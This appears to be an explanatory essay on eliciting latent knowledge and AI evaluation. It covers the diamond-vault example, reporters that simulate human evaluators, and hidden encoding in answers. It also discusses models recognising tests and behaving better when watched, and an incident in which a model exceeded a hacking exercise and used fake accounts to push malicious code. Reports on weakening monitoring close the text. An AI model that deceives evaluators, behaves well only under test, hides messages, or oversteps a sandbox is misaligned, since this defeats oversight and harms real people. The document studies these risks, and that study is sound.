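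A designer can still make a false match less likely. Running the same procedure on an untrained network shows how much the map can achieve by itself. Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs also helps, because the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Othello-GPT's board representation passes both kinds of test. The probes did far better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and the edits worked on boards that no game can reach. A simple edit, such as adding one direction, also gives the researcher less room to supply the answer than a flexible non-linear map does.

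Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no difference. By this standard, the rule-like neurons in Othello-GPT are only part of the explanation, because the network often found the same moves without them. A designer may not need a unique explanation for some purposes, such as deciding when to trust a network. Two explanations that correctly predict how the network will respond to new inputs are equally good for that, but if they differ on which concept it uses, the designer can't tell from them which is right.

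With medical scans, it may be easier to test for the shortcut than for the concept. Nobody can list the variables a network should calculate to diagnose pneumonia, but every scan comes with the name of a hospital. A designer can train a linear probe for the hospital, use it to shift the network's activity from one hospital's pattern towards another's, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Because pneumonia is more common in some hospitals, the probe might also pick up signs of the disease, so the designer should train it on patients with the same diagnosis. If shifting the activity then changes the network's diagnosis, the network is probably using the hospital. If it doesn't, the network may be relying on the lungs, or it may store the hospital in a form a linear probe can't find.

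## Training and checking when people cannot judge the answer

The methods so far depend on someone knowing the right answer for at least some of the inputs that matter. If a radiologist misreads a scan, a laboratory test may still show whether the patient has pneumonia. A verifier can test a program by running it on new inputs. For some questions, people have no such check. They may have to decide whether to approve a plan too complicated for them to follow. A model trained on their approval can learn which plans look good to them, whether or not the plans work.

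In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge when people can't judge its answers. Latent knowledge is information that the model uses but that people can't see in its output.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

One example is an automated vault that guards a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't understand most of the vault's controls. A network called the predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search program tries many series of actions with the predictor and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Those actions might stop a thief, or they might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

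The predictor must take the picture into account to predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft. Some feature of its calculation therefore tracks the tampering, and its predictions would be worse without that feature. To draw on this information, the designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when people cannot be sure.

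At least two kinds of reporter can get the training answers right. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into the terms people use. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "yes" if the diamond is in the room. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Christiano had earlier called these the intended policy and the instrumental policy.

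These are the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the camera | an obvious photograph | no | no | no |
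| A thief takes it and hides the theft perfectly | the diamond | none that is reliable | no | yes |

The two reporters have the same loss on the first three rows. Only the last row distinguishes them, and people can't label it correctly. If the designers included it in training anyway, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training situations in a way that a model can learn to predict, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

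### Staging thefts to get better labels

The designers could ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits weakness 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the example "not safe", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

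But the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor detected the trick, which is the best the direct translator could do. The two would still give different answers about an attack that relies on physics no person understands, but no human operator can stage such an attack.

Christiano and colleagues also considered using AI assistants to teach people more science, so that the operators could stage more sophisticated attacks. They object that training a predictor may take far less computation than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that people can follow. The assistants would then need far more computation than the predictor to match its knowledge. Better labels are useful in practice because they reduce the number of situations in which the reporters differ, but they don't guarantee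 that none remain.

### Which reporter costs less to learn

When the labels fit both reporters, the result depends on which one training favours. Suppose training favours the reporter with the shorter description. The human simulator must include a model of how people form beliefs from a video. Describing that model takes considerable length, but the length does not grow with the size of the predictor.

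The direct translator needs a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables, and that rule can get longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents solid objects, the diamond is easy to find. If it represents molecules, the rule also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a diamond. The rule needs more steps if the predictor represents atoms or fields.

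Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units and the direct translator has 100 units for each level of description between the predictor's terms and ours. Training should favour the translator at three levels, where its complexity is 300, and the simulator at fifteen, where the translator's complexity is 1,500. The designers could train a separate reporter for a single question, which makes the translator simpler because it then needs only a few concepts. It would then take more levels for the simulator to become the simpler of the two, but a large enough predictor could still reach that point.

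Christiano and colleagues don't find the example of ever finer physics very realistic, and note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about predictors whose internal workings don't correspond neatly to any concept people would recognise. The argument shows only that the simulator could become the shorter option at some model size. Without measurements of either length, a designer can't tell whether a given model is above or below that size.

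There is also a good argument that answering honestly is simpler than simulating a human. The predictor has already worked out what happens, so the direct translator only has to look it up. The human simulator has to represent human concepts and all the relations between them, then reason with them from scratch. Christiano and colleagues say it is plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

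In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones, and the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this as a sign that giving the intended answers can be the simplest way to fit flawed labels. But the strong models also copied some of the mistakes, which Harris and colleagues expect mainly when the errors are systematic. For instance, if evaluators tend to reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a short rule that fits many labels.

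The argument for honesty depends on what the model has already learned. It assumes that modeling human beliefs takes extra work, but a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe in order to predict their writing. A reporter built on it could reuse that knowledge, which makes simulation easier. Training on human writing probably also gives the model concepts closer to ours, which makes translation easier. An example about a network that predicts video can't show which effect is larger.

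### Three penalties and their counterexamples

Designers might try to discourage the human simulator by adding a penalty to the reporter's loss. In early 2022, Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for this and other kinds of ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the group received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample the group had listed so far, even if the group then found a new one, so a prize did not mean that the proposal worked.

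One penalty from the original report increases with how much of the predictor's calculation must finish before the reporter can answer. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces at the very end. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, so the penalty should favour the translator.

The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera, so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond later. After computing the tampering, the predictor has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is established can therefore stop earlier than the direct translator, but it gives the wrong answer in the cases that matter,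 when the diamond is stolen and people believe it is safe.

A second idea is to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI. The designers could train a second model to guess the predictor's state from those answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good. The direct translator's answers contain more information about that state than the human simulator's do. For example, if two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, only the direct translator gives different answers.

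But the reporter could pass on the information in code. For example, "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" could mean different things to the second model. The designers can prevent this by allowing only "yes" and "no" and by checking that the answers are consistent with one another. The reporter could still encode a message in its answers to questions that people can't check and that have little to do with the other questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It would continue to tell people what they already believe about the diamond.

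The third proposal puts an information bottleneck between the predictor and the reporter. A separate network compresses the predictor's state into a short code Z. The designers train this network to keep enough information to answer a set of questions, and penalise it if another network can reconstruct the video from Z. The human simulator needs the details of the video to work out what a person would believe. Without those details, the reporter might do best by answering honestly.

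This fails if the compressing network does the simulation itself. Say there are twenty yes-or-no questions. A 20-bit code can hold either the true answers or the answers a person would give after watching the video. Both codes match the training labels and discard the rest of the video. The code for the person's answers can even be shorter, because it can leave out differences that people couldn't notice.

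It isn't clear that a network could build such a code efficiently. The obvious method is to consider every possible world that fits the video, which takes far too much computation. The Alignment Research Center expects that the best compressor in practice would translate in some places and simulate in others.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent counterexample, however unlikely, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than any they can test. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. For a designer with a particular model, the same penalties may still be worth using, since each makes it harder for the simulator to reach a low loss. The designer can use the counterexamples to decide what to test for, and they show that a low loss with the penalty in place doesn't prove that the reporter is honest.

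### What the causal diagrams prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, states the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for facts about the environment, for the model's decisions and for its reward, and arrows that show which nodes affect which. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the model observes the fact before it decides.

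In one of the paper's examples, a model reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers a question about sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make a good guess. But the reward can depend only on what the developers observe, and they have no record of sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct. It calls an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

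Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities are the model's own. A football referee who relies on accurate linesmen is honest but not truthful on the rare occasion when they mislead him. For a capable enough model with enough information, the paper proves, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sound aim, as long as the evaluator can recognise them.

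Two further theorems cover evaluators who can't always do so. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, as with the 50 wrong labels, every model that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the model can't predict them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may produce either an honest model or one that simulates the evaluator.

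This last theorem assumes that training is indifferent between models that do equally well on the training data, which the paper defines as meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce either model. Real training favours some models over others, as the networks that nearly always chose colour over shape showed, and it might reliably favour honest answers. The theorem implies that correct rewards alone can't establish this. The theorem would not apply if a designer had independent evidence that the direct translator was easier for a given network to implement.

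The paper also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The earlier argument about difficulty concerned the opposite case, in which the two descriptions have come to differ. So even when translating between the descriptions is trivial, the rewards don't distinguish an honest model from one that simulates the evaluator.

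The paper proposes no solution, but one of its examples shows how new instruments can let people judge more answers. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a new instrument in the vault, such as an extra camera, can let people label examples that nobody could label before. However, Christiano and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that fool every camera.

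### Experiments with hidden knowledge

To score a method for this problem, researchers need to know the right answers, so they use questions that people can judge. They either train a model to hide what it knows or deliberately give it flawed rewards.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment of the first kind. Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers often recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models that had learned to keep secrets. Some used a secret word, or the user's gender, while denying they knew it. Several techniques, including some that relied only on the models' outputs, helped auditors uncover the secrets.

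These results show that a model can have an answer it doesn't give, and that people can sometimes extract it. But the researchers already knew the secrets, which were in ordinary human terms. In the vault, the designers could train a probe only on situations that people understand. In all of those situations, "the diamond is in the room" and "people will believe that the diamond is in the room" are either both true or both false, so the probe could learn either one. Other methods of looking inside a network don't remove the ambiguity, since several explanations often fit the same activity.

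Harris and colleagues deliberately used flawed rewards to train their models. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator, for example how easily the user can sway it. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and will extend that pattern to the better one.

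They tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, contradicting them earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was described in the prompt. After training, the researchers described an evaluator that nobody could sway (s = 0). The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked well in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three.

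This training was more informative than any people could provide for the vault. Whenever s was below 1, the truthful answer earned a higher reward, so the training data contained many distinguishing inputs, which the prompts identified. The experiment shows that a model can learn to separate the truth from an evaluator's weakness when the rewards reflect the difference, but not what happens when no evaluator in training can tell the difference.

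Their other experiment used articles with a political slant. A model trained on articles labelled with their slant and then asked for unbiased answers was even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before training on any of the slanted articles, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the biased data.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

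A model that has answered honestly in every test may have learned to answer honestly in all cases, or only when it appears to be tested. Both rules fit the test results equally well. If the model can recognise tests, it can use the signs of a test as a cue, much like the metal token on an X-ray, to tell the cases people check from the cases they don't.

A long run of good results proves much less if the model can recognise tests. A model that would do something forbidden in 20% of real situations has a 0.8⁵⁰ chance, or about 1 in 70,000, of passing 50 independent tests if it can't recognise them. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 1% of tests and has a 61% chance of passing all 50. A tester who initially thought this model and a safe one equally likely would still see a 38% chance of having the unsafe one after 50 perfect results. More tests would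 help only if some of them were hard to recognise.

A model may notice that it is being tested without behaving differently. Researchers can check whether this awareness affects behaviour by adding or removing the awareness, much as they edit the board represented inside Othello-GPT. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reports that removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Ordinary tests therefore made those models look better behaved than they were. Testers can't count on detecting the awareness, because more capable models may be better at concealing it (Apollo Research, 2026).

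Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may have recognised the test, as an incident in 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Among other things, it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. If better training taught these models to respect limits, the improvement should carry over to real use, but it may not if they behaved better because they recognised the evaluation.

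UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers can hardly compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't when there are so few runs without suspicion.

Instead of staging a convincing test, developers can monitor models in real use, usually by having another language model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow such monitors to catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

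### An outside judgement of one developer's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Its reasons are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that tests and experience with earlier models make severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

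In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

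METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not examine the models independently for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who described the diamond and its vault, sees a similar weakness across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. It is easier to show that a model has limited capabilities than that it has good intentions, but this reassurance lasts only until models improve. Each more capable model needs a new assessment, and if it is also better at recognising tests, the same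 tests will provide less evidence about it.
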